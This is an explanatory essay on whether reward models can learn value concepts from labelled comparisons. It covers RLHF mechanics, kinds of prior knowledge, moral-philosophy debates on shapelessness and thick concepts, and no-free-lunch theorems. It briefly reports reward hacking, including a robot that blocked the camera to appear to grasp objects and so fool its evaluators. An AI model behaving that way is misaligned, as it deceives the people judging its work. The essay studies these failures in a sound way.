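# Whether reward models can learn value concepts from labelled examples without domain knowledge

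## How a reward model learns from labels, and what counts as domain knowledge

A reward model is a learned function that gives a piece of text or behaviour a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgements about examples so that it gives higher scores to the options people would pick. They then use the scores to train or steer another system, most often a language model like those behind chatbots. The people who supply the judgements are called labellers, though another AI system can also do this job. A preference label records which of two options a labeller preferred.

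Many of the qualities developers want a reward model's score to reflect are evaluative, such as whether a reply is helpful, honest or cruel. Value concepts are the concepts people use to evaluate things, whether general (good, wrong) or specific (fair, cruel, helpful). Developers usually give a reward model examples and verdicts, but no definitions of these concepts. It is disputed whether that is enough for the model to learn them, or whether it must already know something about values, the labellers or the world. The answer depends heavily on what counts as prior knowledge and what counts as having a concept.

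### Why developers train a score instead of writing one

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Someone has to define the reward, which in a video game can simply be the score. The reward is harder to define for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It is unclear how to write the right reward as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that earns the reward without doing what people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of the task. Rewards for open-ended text are also hard to define,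 because answers differ in many ways that matter to people. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) points out that listing these in advance would be onerous, especially for a notion as hard to define as helpfulness.

People can often recognise what they cannot specify, so Christiano's team at OpenAI and DeepMind learned rewards from people's comparisons. Earlier researchers had done this too, but in small problems or with hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano's team started deep reward learning from comparisons by extending the idea to deep neural networks and much harder tasks.

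A simulated robot or game-playing program starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. Pairs the person declines to compare are discarded. A neural network fits a reward function to all the choices so far, and the robot or program trains to earn more of the predicted reward. The person then compares clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats, with priority for pairs for which several copies of the reward network make different predictions.

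A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. During training, the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, a short formula that multiplies backward roll by a factor that grows with height and a few other quantities. The robot trained on that formula did a less elegant flip. On eight standard robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked almost as well as training on the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results.

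Nine hundred labels is very few, but a backflip is an easy case. It is a physical movement that anyone can recognise within two seconds, and the researchers did the labelling themselves. Cruelty in a conversation can be harder to judge, because it may depend on what the speaker knew or on what happened the year before.

### From comparisons to scores

Labellers give choices and the reward model gives numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

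$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle, estimating who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the labels. This is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

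$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose a reward model scores one reply 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69, that a labeller prefers the first reply. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller prefers the second reply, to which the model gave a probability of 0.31, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. Each pair pushes the score difference towards the labeller's choice in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected reply, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already scores in the labeller's order by a wide margin therefore have almost no further effect.

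The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same probability and the same loss. With language models, labellers compare replies to the same prompt, so Hasanaliyev and colleagues note that one could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. This matters for value concepts because "cruel" is a verdict on a single act, whereas a comparison records only that one act is worse than another, and both could be cruel or neither. Any zero point separating cruel acts from the rest has to come from something other than the comparisons.

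Other labels apply to a single answer rather than a comparison. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that learn from right-or-wrong marks on whole solutions to mathematical problems, and others that learn from a mark on each step of the reasoning. Labellers may also rate answers from 1 to 5, though the most common practice is to record only which answer was rated higher.

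### The pipeline for language models

Developers almost always build a reward model for text from an existing language model, called its base model. The base model has already gone through pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, in which the network learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers add a small output layer that produces a single number instead of the next word, then train the model on the labels.

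*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) set out the pipeline in the form that became standard. The team started with the pretrained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, the contractors wrote model answers and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second, the contractors ranked four to nine of the system's answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts yielded many more training pairs. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs, using the loss given above. In the third step, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn higher scores, and penalised it for drifting too far from where it had started, to limit over-optimisation of the reward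 model.

Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the system to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in some broader sense.

Besides using a reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, developers use them to filter training data or to choose the highest-scoring of several generated answers, a method called best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes these uses.

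### Four forms of domain knowledge

Domain knowledge here means anything relevant to values that the learner has apart from the labels. It comes in four forms, and claims that a system learned "without domain knowledge" usually refer to only one of them.

The most visible form of domain knowledge is a set of hand-chosen input features. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) taught a simulated car its user's driving style by showing the user pairs of trajectories to compare. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars, distance from the centre of the lane and a preference for the right-hand lane. The comparisons set only the weights. A user who hates hard braking could not have taught the car to avoid it, because braking was not one of the features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz,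 Maleki and colleagues (2021) had a neural network learn an additional feature from comparisons in a driving task, and the model then predicted users' choices better.

Assumptions about labellers are easier to overlook. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people make more mistakes when two options are close and hardly any when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought it unrealistic that errors would nearly vanish for easy comparisons, so they assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95. Basu and colleagues used a coefficient for how reliably a person picks the better trajectory. In a pilot with a few users, they estimated it at 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and at 5.65 when people also named the feature that decided their choice. Part of the gap may come from easier pairs in the second condition, but either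 way the noise was not a fixed trait of the person. Fitting a single score also assumes that preferences are stable and consistent. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 8*, note that real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the options are complex. These assumptions determine what the learner takes a label to be evidence of, though they are not knowledge about right and wrong.

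The third form is representations from pretraining. A reward model has to understand the prompt to score a reply sensibly, so developers build it from a language model that already has that understanding. The language model has also learned from a vast record of people praising, blaming, apologising and arguing about what is fair. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can affect scores. Two reward models came from the same developer and the same preference data but had different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

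The last form of domain knowledge is written principles. Developers can skip the scoring layer and prompt a language model to act as a judge. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard length. The judge receives these criteria directly, whereas a reward model trained on labels receives only the choices of labellers who followed written criteria, such as the detailed instructions Ouyang's team gave. Instructions to labellers can still have a considerable effect. In one of the 2017 robotics tasks, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and those labels worked better than artificial ones computed from the task's true reward.

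A learner can lack one form entirely and be rich in another:

| System | Hand-chosen features | Assumptions about labellers | Pretraining | Written principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving style, Basu and colleagues | Seven | Choices noisy but mostly right | None | None |
| Backflip, Christiano and colleagues | None beyond the simulator's readings | Bradley-Terry, plus 10% random answers | None | None |
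| Chat assistant, Ouyang and colleagues | None | Bradley-Terry | GPT-3 | Given to labellers only |
| Prompted judge, Lambert | None | None | A full language model | Criteria in the prompt |

The backflip comes closest to learning from labels alone. In many simulations an episode ends when the robot falls over, so the learner can infer that falling is bad without any human labels. Christiano's team removed those endings for that reason. The chat assistant's reward model contains no hand-written rules, so one could say that it learned helpfulness purely from examples, but its base model was trained on more writing about values than any person could read. If the reward model succeeds, that shows what labels and pretraining can do together, but not how much the labels contributed.

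Every learner has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation to another when both fit the data. If the kinder reply in every training comparison is also the longer one, a score that tracks kindness and a score that counts words fit the labels equally well. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the intended concept in the training examples but is not part of it. Something other than the labels has to decide between the two scores. How much labels can determine in principle is a mathematical question. An inductive bias need not be domain knowledge. For example, a general preference for simple functions has no moral content, and here it might well favour counting words. But a pretrained network that already has a representation of kindness has a bias that does concern values.

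### Four standards for acquiring a concept

Researchers also mean different things when they say that a reward model has learned a concept, and evidence of learning in one sense can be weak evidence of learning in another.

The least demanding standard is agreement with labels on cases similar to the training ones. Developers measure it by holding back some comparisons and counting how many the model predicts correctly. Ouyang's team split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the training labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time. The training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the models had learned roughly what the labellers shared, plus a little that was specific to the training groups. However, the training and test prompts were of the same sort.

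Sorting new kinds of cases is more demanding because of distribution shift, a difference in kind between the cases a system trained on and those it is given later. If the kinder reply was usually the longer one in training but isn't in the new cases, a model that counts words will choose differently from one that tracks kindness. *RewardBench 2* gives some indication of how models handle new material, since most of its prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on its predecessor. Not all of that drop reflects a failure to generalise, because the new test asks for the best of four answers instead of two, which lowers the expected score from pure guessing from 50% to 25%.

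A third standard is that the score should stay correct when a system is optimised against it. This differs from an ordinary test on new cases because optimisation pushes the system towards whatever scores highest, including any cases the reward model gets wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and volleyed endlessly. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a reward model can have low error on its data and still produce behaviour with large regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best available behaviour by the true reward. The paper also proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret in the worst case, but a developer cannot tell from an accuracy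 figure alone whether the error is low enough.

Optimisation can give poor results even when the reward model ranks the answers correctly. In an experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model trained a language model less well than some less accurate ones, because its scores for the answers the language model was currently producing were too close together to give a strong signal. The researchers could know that the accuracy was perfect because the "human" preferences in this experiment came from another reward model.

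When labels are the only standard, "correct" can mean either matching the labels or being right about the task. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp objects learned instead to place its manipulator between the object and the camera, which fooled evaluators into thinking it was grasping. A reward model that scored this trick highly would have matched their labels but been wrong about grasping, and comparing it with more labels of the same kind would not have exposed the error. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, which improved the labels without changing the learner.

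Possessing the concept is the most demanding standard and the hardest to test. An atheist anthropologist may learn to predict very accurately what a community will call blasphemous, even in unfamiliar cases, without ever using the word to condemn anything. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person has the concept or only a good model of how other people use it. The same question would apply to a reward model that passed every behavioural test, and its accuracy could count as evidence for or against possession only given a theory of what having a concept requires.

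## Philosophical arguments on learning value terms from cases

Decades before the first deep reward models, moral philosophers were arguing about whether anyone could learn a value term from examples. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts cruel or kind, and comes to use the words correctly for acts that nobody has pointed out to her. Most of these philosophers accept that this happens, but they disagree about what the child has learned, and so about whether a learner without a child's feelings and concerns could learn it too.

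### Particularism and shapelessness

Moral generalists think that morality depends on principles, such as keeping promises or doing whatever produces the most happiness. Moral particularists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes principles that guide decisions from principles that explain why acts are right or wrong, and a particularist can reject either kind. The explanatory kind matters more for learning from examples, because if some rule connects the plain facts of each case to the verdict, there is a rule for a learner to find, given enough facts and verdicts.

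Particularists usually argue from holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. For example, the humour of a remark is normally a reason to make it, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and it may count for more than usual if the mood is too sombre. Generalists answer that context may change reasons in regular ways. Kant was not a particularist, but on one reading he thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. Holism makes value concepts harder to learn from cases, but there may still be a rule to learn.

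Shapelessness is a more direct threat. It is the thesis that the things a value term applies to share no feature that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) explains how it follows from rejecting principles. If all right acts shared a natural feature, such as maximising happiness, there would be a principle connecting that feature with rightness. Anyone who denies that such a principle exists must therefore accept that "right" is shapeless.

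Cruelty is a common example. Kicking a dog, mocking someone who is easily hurt and forgetting a friend when sending party invitations can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. The philosopher Margaret Little, quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, says that nobody can state what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin makes a similar point about kindness. Refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has also just hurt her feelings, sharing may be kinder.

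Nearly everyone in the debate, including defenders of shapelessness, accepts supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Supervenience guarantees that a list of every possible case, fully described, would give each description only one verdict. In that sense, a function from descriptions to verdicts exists. But a learner sees only a few entries and has to infer the rest. John McDowell, who started the modern discussion, argued in 1981 that supervenience doesn't help with this, because there may be no descriptive way to group the entries that share a verdict.

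Väyrynen distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, on which no descriptive pattern is part of a value term's meaning, from a strong version. On the strong version, there is no such pattern at all, even one that people would have to discover by inquiry. Only the strong version is a problem for learning from labels, because a learner can use a pattern whether or not it is part of the word's meaning. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature. The boldest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, the strong version is true.

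### The argument from conceptual competence

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argued that the fact of learning shows shapelessness to be false. They start from how verdicts respond to descriptive information. Someone hears that a person broke a promise and judges the act wrong. On learning that breaking the promise saved a life, she decides that it was right, and on learning that many more people died as a result, she goes back to her first view. Tsu's account of their argument yields these steps:

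1. People are finite, so they learn a value term from a finite number of cases.
2. After enough cases, they can apply the term correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common and that learners have latched on to it.
4. A value term applies to a case because of how things are at the descriptive level, so what the cases have in common must show up at that level too.
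5. The things a value term applies to therefore share a descriptive pattern, and the term is not shapeless.

The pattern may be enormously complex, and people who have learned it may be unable to say what it is. The three philosophers think the same is true of every concept, including ordinary ones like "game".

If they are right, there is a real pattern to find, but a learner that receives only descriptions and verdicts may still fail to find it. The argument relies on the success of human learners, and children bring sympathy, fear and a good sense of what other people want, any of which might be what lets them notice the pattern. A learner without these traits could see the same cases and settle on a different pattern.

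One could also doubt people's competence with moral concepts. Tsu mentions work in experimental philosophy suggesting that people may have no clear moral concepts, only a mixed set of dispositions to make incoherent judgements. Both sides of this debate set that possibility aside, but this is harder to do for reward models because the people who label their training data often disagree. Some of those disagreements, though, may be over pairs of responses that are close in quality.

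### Family resemblance and patterns made of alternatives

Particularists can reject the move from successful learning to a common feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein claimed that games have nothing in common except being games, and that overlapping similarities hold them together like the resemblances in a family. Tsu represents this with four games, G1 to G4, and three features, F1 to F3. Each neighbouring pair shares a feature, but no feature belongs to all four. Real games can fill the slots:

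| | F1: uses a ball | F2: has opponents | F3: uses a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1: throwing a ball at a wall | Yes | No | No |
| G2: tennis | Yes | Yes | No |
| G3: chess | No | Yes | Yes |
| G4: peg solitaire | No | No | Yes |

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that the four games do share a property, that of having F1 or F2 or F3, which they call a disjunctive commonality. Tsu defends them against the worry that this is trivial, since any four things share the property of being one of those four things. Unlike a list of the four games, the list of features can be used to decide whether a fifth thing is a game. Backgammon, for instance, correctly counts as a game because it has opponents and a board.

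The formula also counts a lawsuit as a game, since lawsuits have opponents, and leaves out ring-a-ring o' roses, which has none of the three features. An added condition could exclude lawsuits and an added alternative could include singing games, but new cases might then require further repairs. Every finite set of games fits some disjunction, so finding one that fits the known games is no evidence that the repairs ever end. That evidence has to come from success on new games, which particularists think they can explain in another way.

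The reply does show that a concept can have a pattern even if its instances share no single feature. Family resemblance is therefore not in itself an obstacle to learning from labels, since a neural network can represent "has feature F1, F2 or F3" as easily as "has feature F1".

Jay Garfield objects that people could grasp a pattern only if it were short and clear enough for them to learn. If it were, somebody should have stated it by now, and nobody has produced a convincing formula even for "game". Tsu adds that if the pattern is too complex to state, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people pick it up. But being unable to state a pattern is weak evidence that there isn't one, since people can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to give the rule it breaks. Garfield's limit also depends on the learner, because a pattern too long for a person to learn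 might be manageable for a network with billions of parameters, given enough examples.

### Prototypes, defaults and neural networks

Critics of particularism argued that people learn moral concepts from instances, and that these instances would have to resemble one another in ways only a generalist can accept. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that this inference is bad. He used two ideas from cognitive science to show how people could learn a concept from instances that share no common feature.

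In the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments on prototypes, people identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins, which suggests that they had learned features of typical birds instead of a feature that all birds share. Tsu thinks this result counts against Jackson, Pettit and Smith's account, which treats easy and hard cases alike. In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (2020), Tsu makes the stronger claim that their model cannot account for typicality at all.

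Response times show how people sort things, but there could still be a pattern in the things they sort. Suppose people call an animal a bird whenever it is similar enough to the typical bird. All birds then share the property of being that similar, and if similarity depends on beaks, feathers and eggs, the property is descriptive. Prototypes undermine the idea that learners need a strict definition, but they are compatible with the kind of sprawling pattern the three philosophers had in mind.

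The other idea was connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units that learn from examples without explicit rules. Blomberg (2007) reports in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* that Dancy used prototype theory and connectionist models to argue that it is at least possible for a natural creature to master a shapeless concept. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Marcello Guarini later questioned this using small networks that classified moral cases.

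Neural networks are difficult to use in defence of shapelessness, because a trained network computes a fixed function of its inputs. If the inputs were purely descriptive and the network classified every possible case of cruelty correctly, its parameters would amount to a finite descriptive specification of cruelty. A particularist could reply that millions of numbers are not a principle, and that the acts they pick out have no real similarity. That may be fair as a point about moral explanation, but this kind of shapelessness would give no reason to think that a machine couldn't learn the term. Success on most cases would prove much less, since the difficult cases might be exactly where the pattern fails.

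John Horty offers another account of competence, based on defaults, which are generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, and withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, lying may be wrong by default, but not in a game where deception is part of the fun. Competence is then largely a matter of knowing when a default fails. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend generalism, argue that nobody could know this reliably in new situations unless a finite number of reasons and defeaters behaved in regular ways.

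Some of their critics respond that people are less competent at moral judgement than the argument assumes. They see moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances. If people learn morality in this way, a system trained on their judgements might, like them, do well near its training cases and become unreliable further away.

Dancy gives experience an even more modest role. As Smith explains in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy thinks that past cases can remind people of the kind of importance a feature may have, but that the authority for each judgement comes from looking closely at the present case. This describes quite well how an experienced person uses a precedent, but it doesn't explain how a beginner, such as a reward model starting from labels alone, comes to see a feature as important.

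### Jade and the measure of similarity

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's second argument doesn't rely on an account of how people learn. If right acts had nothing descriptive in common, people who call them right would be responding to "a mess". It would then be incredible that people apply the word so consistently to those acts and only to them.

Tsu's counterexample is jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry, yet people apply it consistently to both and to nothing else. Every piece of jade is either jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu calls this kind of disjunctive pattern trivial, because nobody codifies morality by observing that wrong acts are either thefts or killings or something else on a list.

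Such a pattern may be far from trivial for a learner, though. A system trained on labelled samples of both minerals could learn to recognise jade very well, but one trained only on nephrite would have no basis for including jadeite, because nothing in nephrite's chemistry indicates that jadeite is also jade. Value terms could be like jade but with an unlimited number of minerals. A system could then learn each kind of cruelty from labels once someone had labelled it, but those labels would be of little help in recognising the next kind.

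Tsu also points out that things are similar or dissimilar only by some measure. Jadeite and nephrite are alike by one measure and different by another. The principle that similar cases deserve the same verdict therefore gives no verdict until somebody specifies which similarities count. This is the problem of inductive bias. A learner that compared acts by the hurt and disregard in them would place kicking a dog near a forgotten invitation, and might learn "cruel" from a few examples. One that compared them by bodily movement would place the kick near a penalty shot. Labels could eventually correct a bad measure, but the learner has to start with some measure that the labels don't supply.

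In *Naturalism and Normativity*, McNaughton and Rawling give an example of a grouping that depends on a point of view. Every tin opener is a physical object, but all possible tin openers make no sense as a group in physics, which has no notion of purpose. Anyone who has wanted to open a tin is able to recognise a new design by what it is for. McDowell thinks that value terms depend on human concerns in a similar way.

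### Thick concepts and McDowell's outsider

Philosophers use "thin" for the most general value concepts, such as good, right and wrong, and "thick" for more specific ones, such as cruel, courageous and honest. Thick concepts are so called because applying them seems to involve description as well as evaluation (*Thick Ethical Concepts*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Calling an act treacherous, for example, conveys much more about what happened than calling it wrong.

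R. M. Hare thought that each thick concept splits into a description and an evaluation. In Blomberg's account of this analysis, calling an act cruel means roughly that it has descriptive qualities A, B and C, and that the speaker disapproves of it because of them. This suggests that a machine could simply learn A, B and C from labelled cases and leave the disapproval to people.

McDowell challenges this idea in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He imagines an outsider observing a close-knit community that admires certain acts and has a word for them. If the concept splits as Hare says, the outsider could learn which acts the word covers and predict its use in new cases "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". McDowell doubts that this is always possible.

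McDowell's outsider doesn't even try to imagine the values behind a term. He is much more detached than the atheist anthropologist who learns to predict charges of blasphemy, because the anthropologist can at least imagine what it is like to hold something sacred. Bernard Williams, who took up McDowell's argument, allowed that an observer can predict a term's use without sharing the values behind it, but only if she can "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point".

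Suppose the outsider learns "courageous" from soldiers holding a position, firefighters entering burning buildings and swimmers going after a drowning child. The rule "acts despite physical danger" fits all these cases, but it fails for an employee who criticises her supervisor in a meeting, whom the community calls courageous although she is in no physical danger. It also fails for a driver who races a train to a level crossing for fun, whom the community calls reckless. People admire courage roughly because it involves overcoming fear for the sake of something worth the risk, and someone who understands this can classify both cases correctly. The outsider can extend the rule to include risks to a career and exclude risks taken for fun, but "worth the risk" is an evaluation, and McDowell thinks there may be no way to complete the rule in descriptive terms.

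In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell describes a kind person as having "a reliable sensitivity" to what situations require, and he counts what this sensitivity delivers as knowledge. In the 1981 paper he traces such abilities to a form of life, which includes shared interests and feelings and a shared sense of what is funny or outrageous. Tsu illustrates this with filial piety. A Chinese observer sees an elderly man in a colourful costume dancing for his aged parents and recognises an act of piety towards them. A foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why the term "filial piety" applies.

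The example is less decisive than it looks, because several showings of one dance are a very poor set of examples. If the foreigner also saw people nursing sick parents and giving up good jobs to live near them, he might well guess that filial piety involves devotion to one's parents, and then recognise the dance as an example of it. But that guess is about what people care about, so he would already be making sense of their admiration, and McDowell could accept that he succeeds.

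### What the argument predicts for a learner with only labels

A learner that has only descriptive inputs and labels is in the outsider's position. If McDowell is right about a term, such a learner could fit its training cases and do well on similar ones, but it would go wrong on cases connected to them only by the concern behind the term, such as the employee in the meeting. More labels would fix each kind of error once someone had noticed it, but new kinds would keep appearing. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view gives more reason to expect that sufficiently varied labels would also reduce errors on kinds of case that nobody had labelled.

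A single experiment is unlikely to settle the matter. McDowell says only that there may be no descriptive pattern. His argument, as Blomberg reconstructs it, needs just one important concept that an outsider could not master, so other terms would still need testing even if a machine learned "courageous" perfectly. If the machine failed, it might have had too few examples.

Few reward models are true outsiders. The backflip network was close to one, but judging a backflip involves very little evaluation. A reward model for text starts from a base model that was trained on many explanations of why people admire courage and resent cruelty. Little's challenge was to say what cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty, but such a model can draw on the word "cruel" and its uses in that text. Its success would therefore not refute McDowell, because pretraining might have given it something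 like the insiders' point of view, or at least a detailed record of it.

### Replies to McDowell

Hare thought McDowell's argument was very weak. He argued that a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness could still learn which qualities people call kind, meet someone with slightly different qualities, and predict that people will call her kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare takes for granted that these qualities are descriptive, which is the point in dispute. He also puts the burden of proof on Hare, who claims that every thick concept has a separable descriptive part. But McDowell, too, relies on an intuition about an imaginary observer, and Blomberg doesn't think anyone has shown that intuition to be correct.

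Blomberg also finds it unclear what the observer's understanding consists of in Williams's account. The observer is supposed to grasp a concept's evaluative point without accepting the evaluation or acquiring a purely descriptive equivalent of the concept. If she can predict every use of the word, a critic may say that she has found its descriptive pattern and merely used imagination to find it.

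Simon Blackburn takes a middle position. He accepts that some terms, such as "funny", "gross" and "divine", are shapeless, but thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" have a descriptive shape. People who hear that someone is courageous learn roughly what she did, namely overcome dangers or difficulties that would daunt others. Blackburn also argues that most value terms should have a shape, because terms with one are easier to teach and learn. If he is right, a model should be able to learn to recognise cruelty more easily than humour. However, the shape he gives to courage depends on what daunts people, which an outsider could learn by observing them but not from a few labelled examples of rescues.

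Väyrynen argues that the problem has little to do with values. Nobody can specify what all painful things have in common without relying on an understanding of "painful", and philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in independent terms. Yet image classifiers can learn to recognise horses from labelled photographs. The lack of an independent definition is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can learn a term from examples. However, horses look more alike than cruel acts do, so cruelty may be harder to learn.

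Some of the apparent disorder may come from mixing contexts. The standard for generosity differs between millionaires and paupers, just as the standard for "old" differs between redwoods and bumblebees. Väyrynen thinks many value terms have a descriptive shape within a single context. Suppose "selfish" means preferring one's own happiness to a greater gain for others, and the context fixes how much greater the gain must be. Everyone who counts as selfish in that context then shares a descriptive property. If a learner were given labels from many contexts without being told which context each came from, the labels would look contradictory even if the standard within each context was consistent. Information about the context might help the learner more than additional labels would.

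McDowell also supported his case with Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, according to which a word's past uses alone never determine its next use. Critics such as Gerald Lang reply that this works against him, because an outsider could then go wrong even about a term that does have a descriptive pattern. Tsu uses the invented word "grue", which applies to things that look green if examined by the end of today and blue if examined later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so labels collected up to now fit the two words equally well, and neither word is evaluative.

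## Mathematical results on what labels can and cannot settle

Any finite set of labels fits more than one rule, as the emeralds that are both green and grue show. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how much the labels leave undecided, and what a learner has to assume to decide the rest.

### No free lunch

Suppose a learner has to sort acts into cruel and not cruel, and each act is described by five yes/no features, such as whether anyone was hurt and whether the agent meant it. This gives 2^5 = 32 possible cases. If labellers judge 20 of them correctly, the labels leave each of the other 12 open, so 2^12 = 4,096 rules covering all 32 cases fit every label. For any unlabelled case, half of these rules (2,048) classify it as cruel and half as not cruel. Even after 31 labels, two rules would remain, and they would differ on the last case.

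No-free-lunch theorems generalise this count. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version in which every possible labelling is equally likely. Every learning method then has the same expected error on unseen cases, one half when there are two labels.

Lattimore and Hutter object to the common use of these theorems as proof that a learner needs knowledge of its domain. They argue that the result depends on treating all labellings as equally likely, which makes the training labels worthless as evidence about anything else. On that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. They favour a bias towards simple rules, and measure a rule's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A program for "cruel if someone was hurt on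 purpose" is short, whereas most of the 4,096 rules have no description much shorter than a list of the labels they assign.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are mostly simple in this sense and that neural networks favour simple rules. They rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision, which still fitted the correct labels better than random ones. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured simple number sequences. A network can therefore start with a useful bias that contains no information about values, although pretraining may add a bias that contains some.

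A bias towards simplicity helps only if the concept has a reasonably short description in terms of the learner's inputs. Defenders of strong shapelessness would deny that "cruel" has such a description in non-evaluative terms, and these results don't refute them. The labels also have to cover the right cases. In an example of Lattimore and Hutter's, the cases are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees labels only for the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably settle on "always 0", the simplest rule that fits, and get the other eight wrong. With labels for a random selection of strings, it would very likely find the right rule. Someone who learns "courageous" only from soldiers, firefighters and rescuers is like the learner that sees only strings beginning with 0, because every example involves physical danger.

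*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes that a method that draws conclusions from data alone must have some inductive bias, and so must do well in some situations and badly in others. Strictly speaking, then, nothing learns a value concept from labels alone. But the bias might be as general as a preference for short programs, and whether such a bias is enough to learn value concepts is an empirical question.

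### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons settle less than verdicts on single cases do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that rewards are often only partly identifiable, because several different rewards can fit even infinite data equally well.

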